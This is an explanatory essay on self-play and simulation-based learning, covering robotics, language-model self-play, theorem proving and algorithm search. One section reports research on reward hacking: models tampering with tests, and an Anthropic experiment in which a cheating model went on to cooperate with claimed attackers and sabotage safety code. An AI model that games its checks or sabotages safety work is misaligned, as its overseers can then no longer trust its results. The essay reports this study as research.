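*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest self-play experiment in driving. A policy trained in a simulator called Gigaflow, where copies of it drove among each other for a total of 1.6 billion kilometres. It learned to change lanes, merge and negotiate junctions without any recordings of human drivers. The experiment has no results from the physical world.

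The policy then set new records on three driving benchmarks made by other groups, and it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. All these tests took place in simulation, including those based on recordings of real traffic. In some of them, the other cars repeat their recorded movements and cannot react to the policy.

The policy also received information about the road and nearby vehicles as numbers, so it did not have to recognise a cyclist in a camera image at night. Its robustness is good evidence that self-play can teach a policy to handle traffic, which is one part of driving. It does not show how often a real car using this policy would crash. *MonoRace* gives reason for caution about crash rates, because its simulator predicted lap times well but was poor at predicting crashes.

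### Plasma control in a fusion reactor

Simulation training has also worked outside robotics. A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion reactor whose magnetic coils hold a plasma, an extremely hot electrically charged gas, away from its walls. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained a policy to adjust the voltages of 19 coils thousands of times a second. The reward depended on how closely the plasma matched a requested shape, position and current.

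The policy learned in a physics simulator and then controlled the real TCV tokamak in Lausanne without further training. It produced several different plasma shapes and briefly held two separate plasmas at once. The designers knew which conditions the simulator modeled unreliably, and they used penalties and ended training episodes early to keep the policy away from those conditions, which gave it less opportunity to exploit the simulator's errors.

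The policy is best compared with conventional controllers, which engineers already used successfully on the same reactor, because no person could adjust the coils this fast by hand. The new method's main advantage was that designers could specify the plasma they wanted and let the policy learn how to produce it. Each experiment lasted only a few seconds, and the demonstration covered one reactor.

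### What the successes have in common

The physical successes have all been in tasks that last seconds or minutes and have a clear measure of performance. Engineers could write down most of the relevant physics in advance and measure much of what remained. A drone race always uses the same gates, and a table tennis ball always has the same size and weight. A robot that tidies kitchens would have none of this regularity, and its success would be harder to judge.

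The machines also had fast or unusual sensors, and most had hardware that suited the task, so the learned policy was only one reason for their wins. Ace's improvement since April 2025, for example, should not all be credited to learning, because the robot also gained stronger motors.

Published results make the record look better than it is, because laboratories choose when to hold a match, whom to invite and which results to announce. Sony's April 2026 release reported that Ace had beaten each of three new professionals at least once in March. Ace's loss to Ono that month appeared only in the June account, as did internal wins over Shiomi and Okano. Projects that never worked on a real machine may not be reported at all.

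Open competitions are a useful check because the organisers set the date and record everyone's failures. The results of the two Abu Dhabi events were more mixed than those in the winning teams' papers, with one win for a machine, one for a human and many crashes. The next large test is the AI Grand Prix. Its final is planned for November 2026, though it will also be held indoors under consistent lighting.

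Only car racing allows a rough estimate of how long physical success lags behind success in simulation. In the other cases, nobody tested the system against human experts in a simulator first, so the table gives no date for success in simulation.

| Task | Expert level in simulation | Expert level in the physical world | Remaining restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone racing against one human | no separate human test | 2022 (Swift); 2025 in an open competition | known indoor course; poor recovery from crashes; a human won in January 2026 |
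| Racing several drones | no separate human test | 2026, against one champion | motion capture for the AI; nine races with a human |
| Table tennis | no separate human test | elite players in April 2025; professionals from December 2025, according to Sony | special sensors and arm; mixed results against men; mostly first-time opponents |
| Car racing | October 2021 (Gran Turismo Sophy) | no comparable published win | real tyres, sensors and the cost of crashes |
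| Road driving by self-play | 2025, on benchmarks | not tested | information supplied as numbers; all tests simulated |
| Plasma control | no meaningful human comparison | worked on a real reactor by 2022 | one reactor; experiments lasting seconds |

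## Does practice on games or self-made problems make language models better at other things?

A language model can attempt any problem put into words, unlike a network built for Go or drone racing, so a habit learned on one task could help with another. A model that learns to go through the possible cases at poker might do the same with a maths problem. Since 2025, several research groups have tested this on small models, which usually scored higher on maths and logic tests after the practice. It is much less clear how much of the improvement came from the practice itself, and whether the models gained any new abilities.

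### Two ways to practise without human problems

Developers start with a base model, a network that has learned to predict text but has not yet had any reinforcement learning. They often then train it with verifiable rewards. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program checks the answer. People normally have to gather a large collection of problems with known answers for this training, but self-play can avoid that step.

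In one design, the model plays text games against itself. A program describes the position in words, the model writes its reasoning followed by a move, and the program applies the rules. After each game, training makes the model more likely to write what it wrote on the winning side and less likely to write what it wrote on the losing side.

One complication is that many games favour one side. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, handle this by keeping a running average b of the result R for each role in each game:

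b ← αb + (1 − α)R, and A = R − b.

A is the credit the model gets, and α sets how slowly the average changes. Suppose the first player at tic-tac-toe averages 0.4 and the second −0.4. A win then gives the first player 0.6 and the second player 1.4, because winning from the worse side is harder. Without these separate averages, the model gradually stopped reasoning. Its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its reasoning scores fell from 44% to 40%.

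In the other design, one copy of the model sets problems and another solves them. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) bases the problems on short Python programs. The first copy writes a program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. The second copy must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. The result comes from running the code, so the check is reliable even when the model could not have solved the problem itself.

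The proposer also needs a reward, or it might set only trivial problems. If the solver succeeds in a fraction s of its attempts, the proposer receives

r = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and r = 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

The proposer earns 0.75 for a problem that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts. It earns nothing for a problem that the solver always or never gets right, since the solver would learn little from it.

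### What playing games adds

Liu, Yu and colleagues trained models on tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a simplified three-card poker. Training took 400 steps on eight GPUs. They then tested the models on eight benchmarks of maths and general reasoning, none of them used in training. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models to imitate 25,000 games played by Qwen3-32B, a larger model. (The number before the "B" in such names is the model's size in billions of adjustable weights.) The table gives average scores from the March 2026 version of the paper.

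| Starting model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play did better than imitation for every model, even though the imitated games came from a stronger player. Training on poker alone was enough to produce most of the effect, since it brought Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4.

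Self-play added only 2.0 and 1.4 points in the last two rows, where developers had already trained the models to follow instructions or to reason. The large gains in the first three rows may therefore partly come from teaching a raw text predictor to work through a problem before answering, which ordinary training also teaches. On the games themselves, self-play also did only slightly better than ordinary instruction training. Averaged over six games, the base model won 18.7% of its matches against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the self-play model won 59.5%, and an ordinary instruction-trained model with no special practice at these games won 57.6%.

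The gains depend on the opponent, so extra training alone does not explain them. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that practice against random moves made the model collapse. Practice against a fixed Gemini model helped at first, but the gains levelled off once the learner had found ways to exploit it. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) report a more extreme result in *MARSHAL*. A model trained at Kuhn poker against a fixed expert scored zero in all five other games they tested, while a model that learned poker by self-play could still play all of them.

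Liu, Yu and colleagues also looked for reasoning habits that might carry over from games to maths, using another language model, GPT-4.1, to label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 maths solutions. Late in training, the trained model worked case by case in 72% of games and 71% of maths solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of maths solutions, which makes sense because few maths problems call for it. Maths scores rose as these habits became more common in the games, which suggests but does not prove that the habits caused the improvement.

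Yuan and colleagues took Qwen3-4B, which was already trained for reasoning, and trained it further on a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi. When the model worked alone, its average on seven benchmarks rose from 60.7 to 62.8, slightly below the 63.8 they measured for SPIRAL's model. The gains were larger when several copies worked together. The average rose from 72.5 to 76.0 when copies debated the answer, and from 79.1 to 82.2 in a cooperative set-up. SPIRAL's model gained only about one point in each of these two set-ups.

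Errors caused by copies of the model ignoring one another or straying from the task became less common, as they should after practice with partners and opponents. But the individual results are noisy. The largest gain Yuan and colleagues report, 10 points on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), is three more correct answers out of 30.

### How much comes from the teacher?

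SPIRAL's three simple games offer limited variety, and writing new ones by hand is slow. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models write new games. One model invents the rules and another turns them into code inside a fixed template, which controls the rewards and what each player can see. A model from a different family then codes its own version from the same rules. If the two versions ever produce different winners, the researchers discard the game. This produced 26 new games, which together with SPIRAL's three gave 336 variants.

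Training had two stages. In the first, a small model learned by distillation, imitating the moves and written reasoning of Qwen3-32B as it played these games against itself. The small model then practised by self-play. Li and colleagues also distilled from the same teacher's play at SPIRAL's three games, and from its solutions to logic, tracking and maths problems that were not games. The amount of training text was the same each time. These are average scores on 13 benchmarks:

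| Starting model | Before | Teacher, non-game problems | Teacher, SPIRAL's games | Teacher, new games | New games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

In the first row, imitating a model eight times as large produced 17.0 of the 19.4 points, and self-play added the other 2.4. Most of the gain from imitation had little to do with games, because imitating the larger model's solutions to non-game reasoning problems added 15.3 points. Training on the new games was therefore 1.7 points better than training on those problems, but on Mistral-Nemo it was 5.8 points worse.

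The games had the practical advantage of needing no answers from people, whereas the non-game problems came from eight datasets with known answers. Training on the games also improved maths more than one would expect. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 45.7 on the maths benchmarks after imitation training on the new games and 40.6 after training on the non-game problems, even though 43% of the non-game problems were competition maths. Li and colleagues point out that many of the new betting and negotiation games require arithmetic. The games helped much less with factual knowledge, where scores rose by only 6.7 points, compared with 28.5 in logic.

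The self-play stage also depended on a technical change. SPIRAL's running averages need many plays of each game, and with hundreds of variants the model meets each one only a few times. Li and colleagues therefore combine two estimates of the expected result:

b = (K · ȳ + κ · m) / (K + κ).

Here ȳ is the average result of the K other plays of the same game in the current batch, m is a prediction based on similar games, and κ sets the prediction's weight. In the main experiments, K and κ are both 4. If the model won three of the other four plays and lost one, ȳ is 0.5. If m is 0.1, then b is 0.3, so a win scores 0.7 and a loss −1.3. A further term adjusts for the position in the game. When SPIRAL's averages were used instead of b, self-play on the new games added only 0.2 points to Qwen3-4B-Base's score and slightly lowered the scores of Mistral-Nemo and GLM-4.

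### Problems the model sets itself

*Absolute Zero* shows transfer from programming to maths. Its main model, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, practised only on programming puzzles it made itself, yet its average on six maths benchmarks rose from 23.9 to 39.1. Its coding average rose from 56.6 to 61.6, bringing the combined average from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-collected problems had a combined average of 48.6.

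Zhao and colleagues contrast the 15.2-point gain in maths with an average gain of 0.65 points for six models that other groups had trained on human coding problems. This comparison overstates the difference, because four of the six started from an instruction-trained model that already scored 37.0 in maths and so had less to gain. The two that started from the same coder model as *Absolute Zero* gained 3.6 and 4.6 points. Training on self-set puzzles still produced a much larger gain, but it brought the model only about two points above the ordinary instruction-trained version.

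Larger models gained more from this method. Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. The 8-billion-weight Llama-3.1 gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on human-collected maths problems. The increase with size has not appeared elsewhere. In *SPIRAL* and *GAMESMITH*, the 4- and 8-billion-weight Qwen models improved by about the same amount. All of these models are far smaller than those that now do well on ARC-AGI-3, so the effect of such practice on a leading model is unknown.

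In *SPICE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) independently tested *Absolute Zero*'s method by running its published code on four other models. All four improved, by 3.5 to 8.9 points on a different set of benchmarks. The transfer is therefore repeatable, though the gains were smaller than the 10.2 points in the original experiment.

In SPICE, the problem-setter reads one of 20,000 documents about maths and other subjects and writes a question that the document answers. The solver must answer without seeing the document. This extends self-set problems beyond code. Qwen3-4B-Base's score rose from 35.8 to 44.9 with SPICE, compared with 40.7 for *Absolute Zero*. However, on one of the four models, SPICE and the best competing method have identical scores on seven of eleven benchmarks. So many exact ties are unusual, and the margins between methods need an independent replication before anyone relies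 on them.

The documents also reintroduce human knowledge into the training. The model did best on maths when the researchers used only the maths documents, and best on general reasoning when they used only the others. The gains depend partly on what people wrote, so this is weaker evidence that self-play alone produces general skill.

### Why self-set problems stall or drift

The rules of a game determine who won, but a model that writes its own maths questions has no such check on its answers. In a method called R-Zero, the model attempts each question several times and trains on the most common answer as if it were correct, even when that answer is a repeated mistake. Liu, Jin and colleagues report that the share of correct answers in R-Zero's training data fell from 79% to 63%, and that the model got worse after three or four rounds.

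A reliable checker like Python prevents this drift, but progress can still stall. The copy that sets the problems has the same knowledge as the copy that solves them, so it has no source of unfamiliar material, and its problems tend to become simpler and more repetitive. Two copies of a Go program share blind spots in a similar way. In SPICE, the documents are meant to supply unfamiliar material. In one comparison, the model scored 43.9 with them and 40.7 without them.

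Training also makes a model's output less varied, because it keeps reinforcing whatever has worked. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, measured this in *Absolute Zero* as a fall in entropy. Entropy is high when the model spreads probability across many possible next words and low when it nearly always picks the same one. It fell more slowly when they stopped training the proposer, probably because the model received fewer updates.

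Researchers disagree about how hard the problems should be. Under *Absolute Zero*'s rule, a problem that the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns the proposer 0.875, and one that it solves half the time earns 0.5. SPICE reverses this order with the reward

r = exp(−(V − 0.25)² / 0.02), where V = s(1 − s).

This reward reaches its maximum of 1 when the solver succeeds half the time, and falls to 0.37 when it succeeds one time in eight. In SPICE, it led to an average score of 44.9, compared with 40.7 for *Absolute Zero*'s rule. But when Chae and colleagues changed *Absolute Zero* to aim for a 50% success rate, accuracy fell by 2%. The best difficulty seems to depend on the rest of the method, possibly because a very hard question based on a document may be badly written, while a hard Python puzzle still has a correct answer.

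### New ability, or better use of old ability?

A higher score may mean that a model can solve new problems, or that it more often solves problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers separate the two with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over all the problems in a test. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then for that problem

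pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves each in 5% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@100 is 99.4%. After training, it solves one problem in 90% of attempts and never solves the other. Its pass@1 rises to 45%, but its pass@100 falls to 50%. The trained model scores higher with up to 13 attempts per problem, and the base model scores higher with 14 or more.

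Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards, in maths, coding and problems with pictures. The trained versions solved more problems when given only a few attempts at each, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a maths and science benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

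A model can reach a correct maths answer by guessing, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's rarest successes. In a set of school maths problems, the model had solved 25 at least once but in fewer than 5% of attempts. For 24 of them, at least one solution was properly reasoned. Guessing is also unlikely to explain success in coding, where a program has to pass every test. They concluded that training had made good solutions easier to find without adding new ones. Distillation could add new reasoning, because the smaller model learned from a stronger teacher.

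The way these models learn makes this result plausible. In a common method, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and each attempt gets credit for how far its reward is above the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. A language model trained this way can learn only from its own successful attempts, whereas AlphaGo Zero could learn from its search.

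But training on some problems could still enable a model to solve harder ones. Suppose a solution needs two unusual steps, and the model takes each with a probability of 1%. It will find the solution once in 10,000 attempts, too rarely to learn from. If practice on easier problems raises each probability to 50%, it will succeed a quarter of the time.

Experiments with longer training support this possibility. *ProRL* (2025), from the chip maker Nvidia, describes a 1.5-billion-weight model trained for more than 2,000 steps on maths, code, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the starting model never solved, no matter how many attempts it was given. The improvement was greatest where the starting model was weakest, but pass@k sometimes still fell on familiar maths. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning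 Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues for the opposite of Yue and colleagues' conclusion when training follows a curriculum.

For self-play, the evidence so far favours the sceptics. Chae and colleagues tested the 3- and 7-billion-weight *Absolute Zero* models and found that they did better than their base models when allowed few attempts at each problem, but worse when allowed many. The drop with many attempts was not statistically significant, so self-play may preserve more of the base model's range than ordinary training does. They also give a formal argument that self-play cannot produce solutions to which the base model gives zero probability. That limit excludes little in practice, because a language model gives almost every text some probability. The more important limit is that a solution must be likely enough to turn up during training.

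Training can be very useful even if it adds no new solutions. A person who asks one question needs the first answer to be right, and would gain little from a hundred answers if only one is correct. When a program can check each attempt, as with a formal proof, the base model's wider range of answers may be more useful.

### Did the models already know the tests?

Many of these experiments use Qwen models and well-known maths benchmarks. The benchmark questions and answers circulate on the internet, so they may have been in a base model's original training data, a problem called contamination. Later training might then help the model recall an answer instead of working it out.

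*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested whether Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised MATH-500, a popular benchmark, by giving it the first 60% of each question. The model reproduced the rest word for word in more than half the cases. It could not complete any questions from a benchmark published after its release. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) found that the same model gained about 21 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with about 29 from correct ones. Models from other families mostly did not improve this way. Random rewards carry no information about maths, so the gain must have come from something the model had already learned, whether that was the answers or a useful way of working.

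This doubt applies most to *Absolute Zero*, since its main results come from Qwen2.5 models and include MATH-500. Its cleanest test is the 2025 AIME, which took place after Qwen2.5's release. The coder model went from one correct answer out of 30 to three on that exam, which is too small a change to support a conclusion.

Contamination cannot easily explain all the gains from practice. OctoThinker-8B, which is not a Qwen model, improved by 8.0 points in SPIRAL. In the same study, playing against random opponents did not help Qwen, so the practice had to be meaningful. But the weak results for Llama and Mistral-Nemo suggest that how much practice helps depends heavily on what the base model already contains.

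### More environments or more practice?

In the distillation stage of *GAMESMITH*, Li and colleagues found that adding more families of games helped more than adding more recorded games. With the number of recorded games fixed, raising the number of families from 4 to 23 lifted Qwen3-4B-Base's average score from 59.1 to 63.5. With all 29 families, the model averaged 62.3 after training on about 1,000 recorded games and 62.5 after training on roughly eight times as many.

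This matches the benefit of varied training in CoinRun and DiscoRL. Li and colleagues also cite several 2026 papers reporting that adding checkable environments improves generalisation more than adding computation on a fixed set. Their own experiment varied the games from which a small model learned by imitation, so it does not show that self-play benefits as much from variety. In SPIRAL, going from one game to three added only 1.1 points, a hint that the first few games matter less in self-play.

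### When cheating transfers

Practice can also spread unwanted habits. A coding environment usually rewards a model for passing tests, and a model can sometimes pass by tampering with the tests instead of solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. Tricks that a robot learns by exploiting errors in a simulator's physics stop working outside the simulator, but learning to cheat can change how a language model behaves on other tasks.

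In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it in real coding environments where those cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing coding exercises. For example, it reasoned about harmful goals and cooperated with people who claimed to be attackers. When the researchers asked it to help with code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

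The experiment shows that training in a narrow environment can change a model's general conduct. It does not show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers deliberately made cheating more likely. When the instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this exercise, the model still cheated, but the misbehaviour mostly did not spread to other situations. This suggests that the model had linked cheating to a broader pattern of bad behaviour, and that permission weakened the link.

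## Which kinds of work can be turned into something a machine can practise?

The coding models in Anthropic's experiment could earn rewards by cheating because passing the tests was an imperfect measure of the work. A Go program is rewarded for winning, and the rules of the game determine who won. Whether a machine can learn a job by practice depends on several things, including how well the reward matches the work. Outside games and robots, the strongest cases so far are proving theorems and finding algorithms.

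### What practice requires

The results in games and robotics point to four conditions:

- The learner can attempt the task a very large number of times, which usually means that attempts are cheap and a program can reset everything afterwards.
- A program can check the result, and the learner cannot easily earn the reward without doing the work.
- The result comes soon enough, and after few enough decisions, for the learner to work out what caused it.
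- If the practice takes place in a simulator, the simulator is right about whatever affects the choice of action.

The number of attempts depends on simple arithmetic:

attempts = environments running at once × training time / time per attempt.

In 30 days, 1,000 environments can complete 43 million attempts at a one-minute task or 30,000 at a one-day task, but none at a three-month task.

Cheating matters most when the task is hard. Suppose a model solves a problem in a fraction p of its attempts and gets a reward without solving it in a fraction q. The share of rewarded attempts that are cheats is q / (p + q). If p is 20% and q is 2%, one rewarded attempt in eleven is a cheat. If the problem is harder, so that p is only 1% while q is still 2%, two thirds are cheats, and training mostly strengthens the cheating.

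A large amount of practice can partly make up for noisy feedback. TD-Gammon got only one result per game, and that result depended partly on luck, but the luck could average out over 1.5 million games.

### Theorems, software, chemistry and management

Four kinds of work show how quickly the conditions can fail:

| Task | Repeated attempts | Reward | Delay | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | cheap, in as many copies as the computers allow | a program checks every step | seconds to days | none needed |
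| Fixing software | cheap for most programs | tests, which are incomplete and open to tampering | often minutes | the program itself, though not its users |
| Running a chemistry experiment | slow, and each one uses up materials | instruments measure the product | hours or days | approximate |
| Managing a team | never twice under the same conditions | people disagree about what success is | months or years | people are very hard to simulate |

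Software suits this kind of practice almost as well as mathematics, because a learner can copy a faulty program, change it, run the tests and start again. The weak point is the tests, since a program can pass them without solving the general problem. If they check a sorting function on only three lists, a program that simply stores the three sorted lists will pass. More tests would catch this, but it is harder to test whether the next programmer will understand the fix, or whether it solves the problem the user actually had. A model that practises only against tests gets no reward for either and may sacrifice them.

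In chemistry the reward can be quite good, since instruments can measure how much of the desired substance a reaction produced, but it is hard to run enough reactions. An automated laboratory running 100 a day would need 134 years to match the 4.9 million games that AlphaGo Zero played in about three days. A learner could do most of its practice in a simulator and use laboratory results to correct the simulator, much as Swift's designers corrected theirs with 50 seconds of real drone flight. But a drone follows the same few equations on every lap, whereas a chemist wants to know about reactions that nobody has tried, and the simulator may be wrong about those in particular.

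Managing a team meets none of the conditions. A manager might deliver a project on time by exhausting everyone, and the resignations might come six months after the reward. Language models could play the employees, but then the learner would find out what works on language models rather than on people. Some parts of the job are more suitable, such as drawing up shift rotas, which a program can practise because it can check each rota against people's hours and skills. The conditions are therefore more useful for judging separate tasks than whole occupations, and the parts of a job that machines can practise may not be the ones that make it difficult.

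### AlphaProof

Lean is a computer language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs, and its software checks that every step of a proof follows from the ones before. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) introduced AlphaProof, which combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning method to write proofs in Lean.

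AlphaProof treats a proof rather like a game. The position is whatever remains to be proved, and a move is a "tactic", an instruction that transforms or simplifies it. A language model suggests tactics, and a tree search adapted from AlphaZero's explores where they lead. Unlike a move in Go, a tactic can split a goal into several parts. To prove that n² + n is always even, for instance, one could treat even and odd values of n separately, and the search would have to prove both cases. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how AlphaProof marks such points in the tree as "AND nodes".

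Lean can check proofs, but a learner also needs problems of suitable difficulty. DeepMind used a version of its Gemini model to translate about one million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove millions of formal statements over several weeks, and learned from every proof that Lean accepted. Even a mistranslated problem can be used for practice, because the resulting statement is still either provable or not.

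For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained during the competition. It generated variations of a problem it could not solve, such as special cases or slightly weaker claims, and learned from the ones it could prove until it could prove the original. Similarly, the Generals.io agent began with the two bases close together.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. But people translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the systems took up to three days on a problem, while students have two sessions of four and a half hours.

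AlphaProof also used much more human material than AlphaZero did. Its language model learned from existing text and then from human proofs in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. The million training problems also came from people. Practice taught AlphaProof how to prove things, but several of the Olympiad problems also asked for an answer, such as all the pairs of numbers with some property. The team asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for hundreds of candidate answers after showing it a collection of hand-written examples, according to a passage of the *Nature* paper that a reader quotes in Wieser's *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), an online forum thread.

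The paper, published in November 2025, acknowledges limitations on other kinds of difficult problem, according to Nature Asia (2025). By then DeepMind had changed its approach. As another reader in the thread pointed out, it entered the 2025 Olympiad with Gemini working in ordinary language, without Lean as a checker.

### What general models now do with Lean

General language models have since surpassed AlphaProof's results. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) gave them a simple program that lets them edit a Lean file, see the errors and keep trying until a proof passes or the money runs out. One of its tests uses 100 research conjectures that mathematicians have already settled, of which AlphaProof had proved 50. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model whose weights are public, matched that with a spending limit of about $0.30 per problem and reached 64 with a limit of $4.89. GPT-5.6 Sol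 proved 78, and it also solved all six problems from the 2026 Olympiad.

These comparisons show that a checker is useful to a model that never trained as a specialist prover, since the model can use the error messages while it works. In one run the model summarised its progress and started again 1,123 times. The comparisons do not show that AlphaProof's training was a bad idea, because they set new models against an old system. They also do not show that practice with a checker has become unnecessary, because the general models have had reinforcement learning too.

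Some of the problems had not been solved before. The Decoder reports that AlphaProof Nexus, a DeepMind system built around a language model, solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, including two that had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences. The reported cost was a few hundred dollars per problem, but most attempts fail. If each of the 353 attempts cost $300, the nine solutions cost nearly $12,000 each. Moalla and colleagues had a similar success rate, settling 8 of 236 open targets.

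*Quo Vadis?* (2026), a survey of AI in science, cautions that the Erdős solutions had not yet appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. This matters less for proofs that Lean has checked, because a referee would hardly need to look for gaps in the argument. The referee would still have to check whether the formal statement expresses the question Erdős asked and whether the result is new.

Moalla and colleagues' system produced a short, valid disproof of a Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous theorem about the shapes of spaces that Grigori Perelman proved in the early 2000s. Whoever wrote the Lean version had left out a hypothesis, which made the statement false. The researchers found several errors of this kind. Even when a computer checks every step, a person has to make sure that the system is rewarded for solving the right problem.

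### Searching for faster algorithms

An algorithm for multiplying grids of numbers, called matrices, is also easy to check. Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices in the usual way takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Two of his seven products are

p = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and q = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂,

and adding them gives a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, which is exactly the top right entry of the answer. A computer can verify any proposed method by expanding the brackets like this. It can score the method by counting the multiplications, so it does not matter whether anyone understands how the method works.

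DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) turned the search into a game for one player and learned it with a version of AlphaZero. The aim is to write

T = u₁⊗v₁⊗w₁ + u₂⊗v₂⊗w₂ + … + u_R⊗v_R⊗w_R

with as few terms as possible. T is a three-dimensional table of numbers that records which products belong in which entry of the answer. Each term stands for one multiplication: u selects entries of the first matrix, v selects entries of the second, and w determines where the product goes. AlphaTensor subtracted one term from T per move and paid a penalty for each move, so it scored best when it reached zero quickly. It did not learn from human algorithms. It practised on its own games and on artificial problems that its designers made by adding random terms together, which meant that they knew an answer in advance.

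*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves programs through a loop that imitates natural selection. A language model alters some of the better programs found so far, an evaluator scores the new versions, and the best survive. The language model's weights stay the same throughout, so AlphaEvolve improves programs for one problem at a time without becoming more skilled itself. Like the systems that learn, it needs a checkable reward, but it depends on a model that already knows how to program from human code and text.

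Both systems found better ways to multiply 4 × 4 matrices, and other researchers then improved on AlphaEvolve's result. The table follows the history given in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025).

| Method | Multiplications | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 64 | everywhere |
| Strassen's method, applied twice | 49 | everywhere |
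| AlphaTensor | 47 | only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0 |
| AlphaEvolve | 48 | needs complex numbers |
| Dumas and colleagues | 48 | everywhere except where 1 + 1 = 0 |

Dumas and colleagues started from AlphaEvolve's method and transformed it into an equivalent one that uses only ordinary fractions, which makes it far more widely usable. They also mention that an earlier work had announced a similar result, so AlphaEvolve may not have been first. By March 2026 there was a further version, described in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026).

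Using 48 multiplications instead of 49 brings a modest practical gain. Multiplying two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices by applying the method repeatedly takes about 255 million multiplications instead of 282 million, or 10% fewer, and the additions also take time.

AlphaEvolve's wider record is similar. A group of mathematicians tried it on 67 problems, and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it slightly improved the best known result on 23, equalled it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. One of the group, Javier Gómez-Serrano, thought an expert could have obtained any one of these results with a few months' work. AlphaEvolve's advantage was that it covered so many areas at once. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same type, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, so the method does not depend on DeepMind's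 own software.

Users usually write the evaluator themselves, and this can take most of the effort. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints they had forgotten to state and which rewards led to valid solutions. They noticed many of these details only when early results went wrong.

### The "Era of Experience"

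David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI is leaving an era of learning from human data. In their view, language models became very general by imitating what people have written, but imitation cannot take them far beyond it. Silver and Sutton predict that in the next era agents will gain superhuman abilities "by learning predominantly from experience".

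The argument continues Sutton's 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson". In The Decoder's summary, Sutton argues that the biggest advances in AI have come from general methods that use a lot of computation, and that these methods have repeatedly overtaken systems built around human insights.

AlphaGo Zero supports Silver and Sutton's view directly, since it overtook a version of itself that had learned from human games. AlphaProof supports it partly, because it needed human examples to begin but went beyond them through practice. Both systems also had a perfect way to check their results, which most work lacks. For other work, Silver and Sutton propose taking rewards from measurements of the world. A fitness assistant might get its reward from the user's heart rate, sleep and number of steps.

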